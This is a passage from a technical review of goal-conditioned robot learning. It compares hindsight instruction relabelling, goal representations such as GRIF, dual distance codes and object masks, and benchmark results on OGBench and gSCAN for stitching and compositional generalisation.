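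The relabelled attempts need special treatment because GRPO is designed for attempts in which the robot acted under the instruction it is now learning from. An exact correction multiplies together one probability ratio for every step so far, and over a long movement the product shrinks towards zero. Its median here was about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues therefore correct only for the current step and accept a small bias. Imitating the relabelled attempts worked much less well than reinforcement learning. An imitation method that they adapted to one set of tasks reached 1.5% success after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

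### What a wrong description does

Training on a relabelled success makes the agent more likely to repeat the recorded actions when given the sentence used as the new label. If that sentence is wrong, the agent learns to do something other than what it describes. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error.

Scattered errors in the descriptions do surprisingly little harm. Cideron and colleagues swapped each of the four attributes in a perfect describer's sentences with a probability of 50%, which left only one sentence in 16 entirely correct. The agent kept 80% of its performance. One reason is that, on average, fewer than two attributes were enough to identify the right object in the room. Another is probably that the right words recurred across episodes while the wrong ones varied.

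Training can fail completely when instructions don't match the behaviour they are paired with. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to close a microwave, and it succeeded 94% of the time. When they repeated the training with the same movements and rewards but shuffled the relabelled instructions between groups of attempts, the success rate fell to 0%.

Some labelling errors all lean in the same direction. A vision-language model asked to describe a video will usually report that something was done, even if the robot arm only hovered. Xu and colleagues therefore let their model answer "Nothing". When the model judges whether an attempt succeeded, it can also answer "unsure", which counts as half a success. They also give it a list of the objects in the scene. Removing any one of these three measures made the method learn more slowly.

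An alternative is to keep doubtful descriptions but give them less weight. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) trains agents to follow route descriptions through simulated buildings. The agents learn by imitating an expert that supplies the right action at every step. When an agent wanders off the expert's route, the original instruction no longer describes what it sees, so a vision-language model writes a new one for the route the agent took. A separate image-text model estimates how well the new instruction matches the views along the way, and this score sets the example's weight in training.

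On a standard test in unfamiliar buildings, the agent reached its destination in 57.2% of attempts without relabelling, in 58.6% with relabelled routes at full weight, and in 62.6% with the weights. The weights averaged about 0.3, and the only fixed weights Kim and colleagues report are 0.1 and 1.0, so part of the gain may come from using a moderate weight rather than from telling good descriptions from bad ones. When a smaller vision-language model wrote the descriptions, success fell to 58.1%. Relabelling saved a modest amount of human effort, since the agent still needed 90% of the expert data to beat the baseline's best result. On a second test, where instructions run to about 120 words, relabelling added only one percentage point, and Kim and colleagues suspect that accurate instructions of that length are harder to generate.

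### One policy for pictures and sentences

Relabelling with sentences is meant to make language goals as plentiful as target states. The alternative is to train mostly on target states, which are already plentiful. Lynch and Sermanet had people operate a simulated robot by remote control and play with whatever was in the scene, with no assigned task. Every window of one to two seconds became an example of reaching a goal image, the window's last frame. For under 1% of the data, annotators also watched a window and wrote an instruction for getting from the first frame to the last.

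Each training step uses one batch of examples with goal images and one with sentences. Each kind of goal passes through its own encoder, and the shared policy learns from both by behavioural cloning. The policy learns to move the arm mostly from the image examples. The sentences are needed mainly so that the language encoder can learn which vectors to produce.

The policy completed 68.6% of test attempts across 18 tasks when given sentences. A policy trained on the same play data with only goal images, and tested with goal images, completed 66.4%. A policy trained only on sentences, with 100 conventional demonstrations of each task, completed 20.0%. Some of the gap between 68.6% and 20.0% comes from the amount of data, because success fell to 47.1% when Lynch and Sermanet cut the play data to the size of the demonstration set. But free play also covers many more situations than the demonstrations,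 so it isn't clear from this experiment how much of the remaining advantage comes from the goal images.

### GRIF: matching sentences to changes

Lynch and Sermanet's training encourages a sentence and a matching picture to produce similar vectors only indirectly, through the policy that the two encoders share. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, explicitly require the vectors to be similar. Their method, GRIF, learned by imitation from recordings of a real robot arm in toy kitchens, about 7,000 with instructions and 47,000 without.

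GRIF matches the sentence to the pair of start image and goal image, rather than to the goal image alone. For example, the goal image might show the grid with red at a1, blue at b2 and green at c3. If red began at b1, the instruction was probably "move the red block left". If blue began at b1, it was more likely "push the blue block away from you". The goal image is the same in both cases, so only the change from start to goal can distinguish the two instructions.

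One encoder, f, turns the instruction ℓ into a vector, and another, h, does the same for the start image s₀ and the goal image g together. The similarity C is the cosine of the angle between f(ℓ) and h(s₀, g). For each instruction in a training batch, C⁺ is its similarity to its own image pair, and each Cᵢ⁻ is its similarity to a pair from another recording. The loss is

−log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / (exp(C⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ⁻/τ)) ],

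where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates right from wrong. With τ = 0.1 and one wrong pair, the loss is about 0.69 if both similarities are 0.8, and it drops to 0.002 if the wrong pair's similarity falls to 0.2. A second term does the same in reverse and picks out the right sentence for each pair of images.

*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023), a blog post about the method, reports that when the wrong pairs came from random recordings, the encoders often learned only to match sentences with scenes. A sentence that mentions a mushroom would then match any kitchen with a mushroom in it, whatever the robot did there. GRIF therefore takes up to half of the wrong pairs from other recordings of the same scene.

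Both encoders start from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP takes one image, so Myers and colleagues duplicated its first layer and halved the weights, which lets it take two stacked images without losing what it has learned. The trained encoders then stay fixed while the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, using sentences as goals where they exist and image pairs for all 54,000 recordings.

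The robot was tested on 15 instructions, such as "put the knife on the purple cloth", across three scenes. Myers and colleagues describe all 15 as unseen, while He and Myers call them a mix of well-represented and novel ones. Perhaps the exact sentences were new but some of the tasks were familiar. GRIF's average success rate across the 15 instructions was 81%. A version of Lynch and Sermanet's joint training reached 30%, and joint training with a simpler rule for aligning the vectors reached 45%. A policy trained only on the 7,000 labelled recordings and their sentences never succeeded.

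GRIF's lead over the sentence-only policy combines the effects of CLIP, the contrastive loss and the unlabelled recordings. The joint-training baseline gives a cleaner estimate of what target states contribute, since it used the same language encoder as the sentence-only policy. Adding goal images and unlabelled recordings raised success from 0% to 30%. Myers and colleagues also removed parts of GRIF one at a time. Averaging their results for each of eight instructions in one scene gives the following figures.

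| Version of GRIF | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74% |
| Encoders and policy trained together | 71% |
| Without the unlabelled recordings | 48% |
| Goal image only, without the start image | 41% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 41% |
| Without CLIP | 8% |

These averages don't quite fit the paper's conclusions. Myers and colleagues write that the version without the start image fails almost completely, but it succeeded in 41% of attempts. The version without CLIP was the one that failed almost completely. Matching sentences to changes still looks like a good idea, since leaving out the start image lowered the success rate by 33 percentage points. Myers and colleagues also conclude that a policy needs unlabelled recordings to achieve a success rate above zero on new instructions, but GRIF reached 48% without any.

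The unlabelled recordings mainly improved how the robot handled objects. When Myers and colleagues removed them, the robot usually still went for the right object but handled it worse. The robot's ability to interpret instructions came from CLIP and the labelled recordings, which additional goal images could not replace. To measure this ability separately, the researchers gave the encoders instructions and checked how often the correct image pair ranked among the five best matches out of 256. The rate was 86% with 7,000 labelled recordings, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000.

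### Larger collections, automatic labels

Robot datasets have since become too large for people to annotate by hand. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on over 100,000 hours of manipulation that people recorded with handheld grippers. Its developers say that segmenting and labeling that much data by hand would be prohibitive. The next stage of training uses about 10,000 hours of data, including just over 1,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings with instructions. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), which covers about 4,000 hours of robot and human data, uses both scripts and a vision-language model to describe robot movements.

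Automatic labelling can also add instructions to recordings that already have one. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model split each demonstration into smaller tasks and write several instructions for each part, some of which mention properties of the objects. Policies trained on the relabelled data did better on unfamiliar simulated tasks. This brings language a little closer to the 1,275 pairs, since one recording now supplies several goals at different scales. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) pairs every frame with one of four kinds of caption, each about a different aspect of the scene or movement, and finds that the kind of caption matters as much as having one.

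A policy can learn to ignore instructions even when they are accurate. If every recording that starts with a mug next to a microwave shows the robot putting the mug inside, the policy can predict the actions from the image alone. Hindsight descriptions don't solve this, because they only cover what the robot did. *CAST* (2025) adds examples of what the robot could have done. A vision-language model proposes other instructions that would have made sense in the same situation, along with simple movement commands, and a policy trained on real robot data turns those commands into actions. The training data then pairs the same view with different instructions and actions, so the policy being trained has to use the instruction to choose the right actions.

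## How far does an agent trained on target states generalise to new ones?

An agent trained on target states can often reach a familiar state from a starting point that was never paired with it in the recordings. With enough varied data, agents trained with the best methods also reach new arrangements of familiar objects. Objects that never appeared in training are harder, and the agents that handle them best receive a goal that marks the object's location rather than its appearance.

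### How far apart two states are

If the red block is at a1 on the grid, the blue at b1 and the green at c3, then swapping red and blue moves each of them by one cell, and so does sliding both one row away from the user. But the swap takes four slides, because one block has to go around the other, while the move away takes two. The temporal distance d(s, g), the least expected number of steps from s to g, captures this difference, but coordinates and pictures do not.

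Unlike distance on a map, temporal distance can depend on the direction. Pushing a block off an open table edge takes one step, and getting it back may be impossible. It does obey the triangle inequality, at least when every action has a certain outcome: for any intermediate state w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. Since the best achievable value is γ raised to the power of the distance, the same fact in terms of values is V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g).

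This geometry gives a network two ways to handle a new goal. The first is interpolation. If every state is about as far from one goal as from the other, mostly the same actions lead to both, so the network can interpolate from a goal it was trained on to a nearby new one. Schaul and colleagues' network did poorly in the room that was left out of training entirely, probably because it had no nearby training goals to interpolate from. The second is stitching, which joins routes from different recordings.

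### Joining two recordings

Suppose a dataset contains two recordings. One starts at s = (red a1, blue b1, green c3) and slides the blue block to b2, which gives w = (red a1, blue b2, green c3). The other starts at w and slides the red block through b1 to c1, which gives g = (red c1, blue b2, green c3). Neither recording goes from s to g, but joining them at w gives a route that does so in three slides, the fewest possible.

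Behavioural cloning can fail here even with hindsight relabelling, because it learns only from pairs of states from the same recording. It trains on s with the goal w and on w with the goal g, but never on s with the goal g, so nothing in its training determines the action for that pair. In the only recording that ended with red at c1, the robot began by sliding red to the right. If the policy copies that action at s, nothing moves because the blue block is in the way.

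An algorithm that learns values can combine the recordings. With γ = 0.9, the recording that moves the red block gives V(w, g) = 0.9² = 0.81. The algorithm then takes the slide from s to w in the other recording, relabels it with the goal g, and sets its value to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Moving the blue block now has a high value for g, even though its recording never reached g. Updating one state's estimate from the next state's estimate is called temporal-difference learning. It works here only if the algorithm also trains on goals from other recordings, the kind of relabelled goal that worked worst for Andrychowicz and colleagues.

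*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) traces the weakness of cloning to pairs of start and target states that are each common in the data but never occur in the same recording. It also found that many of the supposedly unseen pairs in the datasets researchers had been using to test stitching did occur in single recordings. It proposes a form of data augmentation that lets cloned policies reach the target in unseen pairs. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tries to get the same ability from better representations, without learning values.

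### OGBench: mazes, cubes and puzzles

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated tasks that avoid this flaw. Its agents learn offline from fixed recordings without rewards, and each goal is a complete state. Every task has five test goals.

The agent in the maze tests is a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. Each maze has a "navigate" dataset of long runs between random places. Most also have a "stitch" dataset, whose recordings cover at most four cells each, so an agent may have to combine as many as eight of them to cross the maze.

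Other tasks test the agent on new arrangements. In the cube tasks, the recordings show a robot arm picking up random blocks and putting them down elsewhere, and the test goals require it to move, stack or swap them. In the puzzle tasks, the arm presses buttons, and each press switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons and about 16.8 million colour patterns. Some of its goals need more than 20 presses, while the recordings contain only random presses.

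*OGBench* compares six methods:

- GCBC is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning.
- GCIVL and GCIQL estimate the value of the best route that the data supports.
- QRL builds the triangle inequality into its value network.
- CRL estimates how well the recorded behaviour, rather than the best behaviour, leads to each goal.
- HIQL takes GCIVL's value function and trains two policies with it. One picks a subgoal on the way, and the other moves towards it.

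The table gives success rates in percent from *OGBench*, for agents that receive state variables rather than images.

| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, medium maze, stitch | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
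| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

In the large maze, CRL's score drops from 83% to 11% when it has to stitch, while HIQL's drops only from 91% to 67%. Park, Frans and colleagues conclude that methods that learn the best value stitch better than methods that learn the value of the recorded behaviour. The table only partly supports this, because GCIQL is also designed to learn the best value and still drops from 34% to 7%. HIQL reaches 67% and GCIVL only 18%, although they share a value function, so much of HIQL's advantage must come from breaking the route into subgoals.

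Cloning also had some success in the medium maze, where it did better with the short recordings than with the long ones, 45% against 29%. This is possibly because the agent in the long recordings wanders from one random place to another, so many of the copied actions lead away from the state that later serves as the goal. Interpolation seems to be enough to connect a few short recordings, but not the longer chains in the large and giant mazes.

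Even the value-based methods stitch partly by interpolation. On most datasets, even the puzzles, Park, Frans and colleagues got better results when they trained the policy, as opposed to the value function, only on goals from later in the same recording. The policy then has to handle start–goal pairs it never trained on, and the researchers call it unsatisfying that this depends on the "seemingly 'magical'" generalisation of neural networks.

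Interpolation needs recordings that cover many states. In one experiment, Park, Frans and colleagues varied how much random error a scripted robot made while moving a single cube. The trained agent's success rate dropped from 99% to 6% when the recorded actions had no random error. Flawless demonstrations can therefore be worse training data than sloppy ones, because they contain almost no examples of the slightly wrong positions that an imperfect policy soon reaches.

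Methods that rely on shortest routes can fail when the environment is random. One set of mazes contains teleporters that send the agent at random to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. QRL treats a lucky jump as a dependable shortcut. With the point agent, it reached 86% of the goals in the ordinary large maze but 4% in a teleporter maze of the same size.

### Later results on the hardest tasks

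Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared 14 methods on harder versions of these tasks, with datasets of up to a billion steps. Their own method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded stretch in half. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first, then multiplies the values of two halves to get the value of the whole. If a route has 3,000 steps and the algorithm can learn the value of any 50-step piece directly, ordinary updates in 50-step jumps chain 59 estimates together, each built on the last. Halving needs a chain of only 6, so small errors have less opportunity to accumulate.

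Halving only learns values for routes that appear within a single recording. In the grid example, it would learn V(s, w) and V(w, g) but never V(s, g). DCRL therefore adds ordinary updates with goals from other recordings, which stitch these routes together. When Jeon and Lee removed these updates, average success on ten standard tasks fell from 68% to 45%.

The table compares the success rates (%) of DCRL with those of behavioural cloning and SHARSA, which uses subgoals, as HIQL does.

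| Task | Cloning | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 15 | 5 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the datasets are much larger, but size alone explains little of the improvement. Temporal-difference learning solved the 20-button puzzle 19% of the time when it looked one step ahead and 92% of the time when it used longer jumps. Cloning stayed at or near zero on all five tasks, so a very large dataset did not make up for its lack of stitching.

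Long sequences of familiar subtasks remain difficult. Jeon and Lee also used CALVIN, a simulated tabletop where the agent had to finish four such subtasks in a row. DCRL completed all four in 8% of attempts, while the best method with subgoals did so in 3%.

### Describing a goal by its distances

If temporal distance is what matters for reaching a goal, an agent might generalise better if its goal input contained distances in place of coordinates or pixels. In October 2025, Park and colleagues proposed to describe a goal by how far away it is from every state:

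φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)].

They call this a dual goal representation. On the three-block grid, it turns each goal into a list of 504 numbers.

They proved that the list is sufficient for optimal control. To choose an action, an agent needs to know how good each possible next state is, which depends only on that state's distance from the goal. The list contains this distance for every state, so the agent can compare all its actions. If an action has several possible outcomes, the agent averages γ^d over them, where d is each outcome's distance from the goal.

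They also proved that the list leaves out noise. Two pictures of the same arrangement, one in sunlight and one in lamplight, have different pixels, but a robot needs the same number of steps to reach either, so both have the same list. The proof assumes that each picture belongs to exactly one underlying state and that success depends on that state, not on the pixels.

The representation doesn't remove over-specification, however. The robot can move the green block, and an arrangement with green at c1 is at a different distance from most states than one with green at c3. The list therefore still includes the block's position, even if the user doesn't care about it. It omits only details outside the robot's control, such as the lighting.

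A complete list is impractical for a real robot, so Park and colleagues train a value function of the form V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g), where ψ(s) and φ(g) are vectors that two networks compute from the state and the goal. They then give φ(g) to a separate policy as its goal. On 13 *OGBench* tasks with state variables and GCIVL as the learning algorithm, average success rose from 34% with raw goals to 41% with φ(g). Most of the gain came from tasks with objects. Success rose from 52% to 89% with one cube, from 35% to 60% with two, and from 46% to 72% in a scene with a drawer, a window and button locks. It fell from 47% to 31% in a task where the ant dribbles a ball. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the test goals in three environments, φ(g) was more robust than raw goals.

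Results with camera images were mixed. Success in the large ant maze rose from 26% to 40%. On two image-based button puzzles, raw goal images gave 22% and 65% success, but every learned representation that Park and colleagues tried, including their own, gave 0%. They suspect that the network compares two images more easily when it receives them stacked together than when it first compresses the goal by itself. Success with raw goal images also dropped to 0% when the network had to process the two images separately, which supports this explanation. With images, the harm from compressing the goal can therefore outweigh the benefit of a better representation.

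### Testing whether the distances matter

In September 2026, Sakib and colleagues tested whether more accurate distances lead to better control. In a maze with no randomness, a program can compute the shortest route between any two cells. They used these routes to build exact versions of the dual representation, with distances from up to 256 places, and left the rest of the training unchanged. Over five maze tasks with GCIVL, agents succeeded 48% of the time with exact distances and 51% with learned distances. Across nine comparisons with two algorithms, the exact version was clearly better twice and clearly worse once.

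Next, they distorted the exact distances. The strongest distortion of the far-off distances partly reversed their order, so that among distant goals, the farther ones tended to look closer. In the large ant maze, success was then 6.4 percentage points lower with GCIVL and 5.1 lower with CRL, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each maze cell worked as well as using the exact distances.

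A better description of the agent's own position had a far larger effect. An ant's state includes its joint angles and speeds as well as its x and y coordinates, and two places on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates. Sakib and colleagues added 256 position features, which are sine and cosine waves of x and y at fixed random frequencies. These features make neighbouring places easier to tell apart. The table gives success rates for GCIVL in the large ant maze.

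| Goal input | Position features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | No | 15.7% |
| Exact distances | No | 30.0% |
| Random numbers | No | 31.9% |
| Learned distances | No | 32.2% |
| Raw goal | Yes | 71.0% |
| Learned distances | Yes | 83.9% |

In the rows without position features, the dual representation doubled the success rate of raw goals, but so did random numbers. This suggests that the representation helped in this maze because it gave each goal a long, distinctive code, not for the reason given in the theory. With position features, learned distances still added 13 points.

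Better encoding raised a weak algorithm's success from 32% to 84%. CRL, a stronger algorithm, had already reached 82% in this maze without position features. Adding exact distances to the description of the agent's own position raised CRL's success by only 9 points.

The agents' success with random codes as goals also limits what the experiment can show about new goals. The codes for two neighbouring cells have nothing in common, so a network can't use one to guess how to reach the other. The agents presumably did well because the recordings covered the goal cells, so the experiment tested whether they could reach known places from various starts. Withholding part of the maze from the training goals could give a different result, because an agent could then use the distances between cells to interpolate.

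These results cover only maze navigation from state variables, not tasks with images or objects. Sakib and colleagues report that the benefit of position features did not carry over to robot-arm tasks. They didn't repeat the damage tests on the cube and drawer tasks where Park and colleagues saw their largest gains, so distances may still matter there. Park and colleagues' experiment with exact distances, on an abstract version of the button puzzle, doesn't settle this because they described both the goal and the current state by distances, and the improvement could have come from either.

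### Objects that training did not include

When the goal is a photograph of an unfamiliar object, the policy may not recognise the object in its own camera view because the pixel pattern is new to it. To avoid this, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues used a mask as the goal in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026). The mask is a black image the same size as the camera image, with a white box where the target object is. The system redraws the mask at every step, so the box grows as the camera on the robot's arm approaches the object.

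They trained simulated arms by reinforcement learning to reach for one of several objects on a table, and compared five kinds of goal:

- a mask
- the object's 3D position, taken from the simulator
- a close-up photograph of the object
- a one-hot code, which is a row of 20 zeros with one of them changed to a 1 to identify the object
- a CLIP text embedding, the 512 numbers that CLIP computes from a written description of the object

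Shahriar and colleagues trained agents on fifteen objects and held out five others for testing. Agents given masks as goals came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of attempts, for both familiar and new objects. Agents given 3D positions did so in 98.9% of attempts for familiar objects and 98.8% for new ones. Agents given photographs, one-hot codes or text embeddings learned poorly within the 300,000 training steps, and the researchers conclude that image and text goals limit generalisation to new targets.

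Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, ran a smaller test of grasping, with five training objects and three new ones. When testing, they counted touching the target with one side of the gripper as a grasp.

| Goal | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the object | 62% | 28% |
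| One-hot code | 13% | 20% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

The photograph result shows a failure to generalise, because the agent had learned to grasp most familiar objects. The one-hot agent had hardly learned the task, so its two figures are weak evidence about generalisation. In principle it has no way to handle new objects, because a new object's code has its 1 in a position that was always 0 during training.

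Masks generalise well partly because they spare the agent the difficult part of the problem, recognising the object. The agent only has to move towards a white box, which looks much the same whatever is inside it. In these simulations, the program that drew the masks had the position of every object. On a real robot, a pretrained object detector has to locate the objects, so success with new ones depends on the detector.

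Wang and colleagues measured this dependence by giving the trained agent masks from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. The agent still grasped familiar objects 90% of the time. It grasped a new object alone on the table in 82% of attempts. With two other objects beside it, that rate dropped to 67% because the detector sometimes marked the wrong one. When they used the detector's masks during training as well, success fell to between 21% and 28%.

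Shahriar and colleagues got better results on a real arm, using a policy trained in simulation on perfect masks. It came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of attempts and of new ones in 92%, with 25 attempts per set of objects. When they trained another arm from scratch in the real world, it mastered reaching for four objects with the Detic detector but failed with Grounding DINO. The reward depended on the size of the mask, and with Grounding DINO the agent learned to collect reward from false detections.

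Reaching is also an unusually favourable test for masks because the same movement works for a cup and a banana. Picking them up takes different grips, and a white box does not show where the handle is, although the agent can still look for it in the camera image. Shahriar and colleagues trained agents to lift objects, and nine of eleven training runs with masks passed 90% success, but they tested these agents only on the six training objects.

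The poor results for text embeddings are weak evidence against language goals in general. The agents had to learn by trial and error what 15 descriptions referred to while also learning to control the arm. The detector also takes a text description, and it found new objects fairly reliably because it had learned from a huge number of labelled pictures.

### More objects than in training

Adding objects creates a different problem from replacing them. If a network receives the positions of three blocks as one list of numbers, a fourth block makes the list longer than the network can accept. A camera image stays the same size, but the network hasn't been trained on scenes with four blocks.

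A policy can avoid the fixed length by treating each object separately. It applies the same small network to every object's description and current goal, then combines the results with an operation that works for any number of objects, such as addition. What it learns about moving one block then applies to every block. This design suits tasks in which objects have interchangeable roles, and it fits target states well because a target state divides naturally into one part per object.

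Ståhlberg and Geffner's planning agents receive each scene as a set of facts about separate objects, and this set can grow with the scene. The best agents solved every block-stacking test, even though each had more blocks than any training problem. The agents received perfect facts and chose abstract actions, such as putting one block on another, so they didn't have to see the blocks or control an arm.

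The cube tasks in *OGBench*, which involve controlling an arm, use the same number of cubes in training and testing. Even so, GCIQL's success rate fell from 68% with one cube to 3% with three and 0% with four. SHARSA, trained on far more data, reached 74% with four cubes and 15% with eight. Each extra cube multiplies the number of possible arrangements and usually lengthens the route to the goal. A policy that can accept any number of objects would still have to plan these longer routes.

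## Does learning from sentences let an agent follow new combinations of words?

Agents that learn from sentences can often follow a new instruction if it only requires them to pick out something described by a new pairing of familiar words, such as a colour and a shape. They are much less reliable when a new combination calls for movements they have never put together, and they can only guess when success depends on a fact that was missing from their training. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small simulated worlds between 2019 and 2021, and it tells us more about what makes generalisation easy or hard than about what the best systems can do now.

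### Fourteen words, ninety instructions

Suppose a robot takes instructions that consist of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "lift the red cube". With 3 verbs, 5 colours and 6 shapes, its 14 words form 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 instructions. A robot that learns what each word means could train on 60 of these and follow the other 30 without practice. The benefit grows with the length of the sentence, since adding four size words would bring the vocabulary to 18 and the number of instructions to 360.

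However, a network can learn to follow sentences without computing its behaviour from their individual words. One network might combine a separate contribution from each word, while another might store 60 unrelated responses, one per sentence. Both would score perfectly on the 60 training instructions, and training measures only that score. The network with stored responses would have no basis for responding correctly to the other 30 instructions.

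The argument also assumes that actions combine as neatly as words do. Lifting a red cube takes the same movement as lifting a blue one, but opening a drawer and opening a jar take very different movements. A robot could interpret every word of a new instruction correctly and still lack the skill to carry it out.

### Words against arbitrary codes

*ACTRCE* tested whether the words themselves help by giving an agent the same instructions in three forms. The agent moved around a room in the 3D video game Doom and learned by trial and error, with hindsight relabelling. The instructions were sentences such as "Go to the green torch", with 56 for training and 15 held out. The first version of the agent read them word by word with a small network trained from scratch. The second used a sentence encoder pretrained on other text. The third received a one-hot code for each instruction, so the codes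 for "green torch" and "green pillar" had nothing in common.

With seven objects in the room and one target per instruction, all three versions succeeded on 80% of attempts at the training instructions, so arbitrary codes were no handicap when there were few goals to learn. The researchers then joined pairs of instructions with "and", which created far more goals. Success on the training instructions rose to 97% for the word-by-word version and 88% for the pretrained version, but fell to 24% for the version with codes. The version with codes could not interpret joined instructions that were absent from training. On these, the word-by-word version succeeded on 83% of attempts and the pretrained version on 62%.

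These averages come from only two training runs per version, so the difference between the two language versions may not be reliable. When the researchers replaced a word in each single-target instruction with a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red", the agent with the pretrained encoder still succeeded in 66% of attempts at training instructions and 62% at held-out ones.

The experiment shows that an agent benefits when its goals share parts. Coordinates can provide shared parts as well as sentences can, since each part of the target state (red a2, blue b2, green c3) recurs in many other goals. *ACTRCE* presents the comparison as one between language and non-language goals, but its non-language goals are one-hot codes, which are a poor substitute for target states because they share no parts.

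### What the agent sees

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, kept the network simple and varied the environment. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent from camera images in a simulated room with everyday objects. During training, the agent practised finding every object in a set but lifting only some of them. When instructed to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. Another agent practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then placed the remaining objects correctly in over 90% of attempts.

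These tasks can take around 50 actions, so the agent had to do more than match words to pictures. But as Hill and colleagues point out, lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape. A new pairing of "lift" with "pencil" therefore required almost no new movement, which makes it a relatively easy test of whether the agent can combine words.

The word "not" was harder. In a room with two objects, the agent learned to follow both "find a box" and "find something that is not a box". Hill and colleagues then tested it on "not" instructions that named objects never paired with "not" in training. An agent that had practised "not" with 6 objects chose correctly in 40% of trials, worse than chance. With 40 practice objects the figure was 60%, and with 100 it was 78%. They suspect that, with few objects, the agent treated "not a box" as a name for the other objects it had practised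 with, which was enough for a perfect score on the training instructions.

The agent's view also affected how well it generalised. In a smaller version of the putting task, with three practised objects and seven held out, an agent that saw a flat grid world from above succeeded in 40% of test trials, while an agent in the 3D room succeeded in 63%. When the researchers gave the grid-world agent a smaller view that was always centred on itself, its success rate rose to 60%. A centred view probably helps because a situation looks much the same wherever in the room it occurs.

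Seeing objects from several angles helped too. In one test with new colour–shape pairs, an agent that could move around chose the right object in every trial. A network of nearly the same design, trained to answer "left" or "right" from a single image, was right 80% of the time.

One of their control experiments raises doubts about how much language contributes. The agent faced eight objects of two types, such as four red squares and four red circles, and only one type earned a reward. One version of the agent received the name of that type. The other had to try an object and, if it was rewarded, collect the rest of that type. Both trained on half of the possible colour–shape combinations and were tested on the other half. Counting only episodes in which the first choice was right, the two versions had similarly small drops in performance on the new combinations.

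Hill and colleagues don't consider this evidence conclusive, and the task involved no verbs. But the evidence suggests that some of the apparent generalisation over words is generalisation over what the agent sees, which could help an agent trained on target states just as much.

### The right place, the wrong movements

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) sorts new combinations by type. The benchmark, Grounded SCAN or gSCAN, places an agent on a 6×6 grid with coloured shapes of several sizes and gives it instructions like "pull the small red square while spinning". Networks receive the contents of the grid as symbols, so they don't have to recognise objects in images. They learn by supervised training on more than 300,000 demonstrations, and an answer counts as correct only if every action is right.

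Ruis and colleagues left several kinds of example out of the training data and tested each kind separately. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with a Transformer that attends both from words to grid cells and from grid cells to words. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct answers.

| What training left out | 2020 network | 2021 Transformer |
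|---|---|---|
| No particular combination | 98 | over 99 |
| The phrase "yellow square", though yellow squares were targets | 55 | over 99 |
| Red squares as targets | 24 | over 99 |
| "Small" for a circle of size 2 | 35 | over 99 |
| "Push" with a square of size 3, which needs two pushes per cell | 93 | over 99 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| "Cautiously", except in one example | 0 | 0 |
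| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 |

The 2020 network averaged 55% on "yellow square", with a standard deviation of 39 points across training runs. The same network, trained on the same data, could do well or badly by chance. One would expect this if the training data fit both a rule that combines the words and a rule that doesn't.

The Transformer nearly solved every test that depends mainly on finding the right object. It did so without a first-person view or any trial and error, so a better network doesn't need the conditions that helped Hill and colleagues' simple one.

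The remaining failures come mostly from how the agent moves, not from identifying the object. The south-west test contains no new words. The command may be just "walk to a blue square", and the agent has practised walking west and walking south. Yet the Transformer ended in the correct row or column in nearly 80% of attempts but never in both. It reached the right cell 98% of the time in the "cautiously" test and 88% of the time in the "pull while spinning" test, but it moved in the wrong manner. Replacing the sentence with the target's coordinates would probably not help with the south-west problem, because the network already attends to the right cell.

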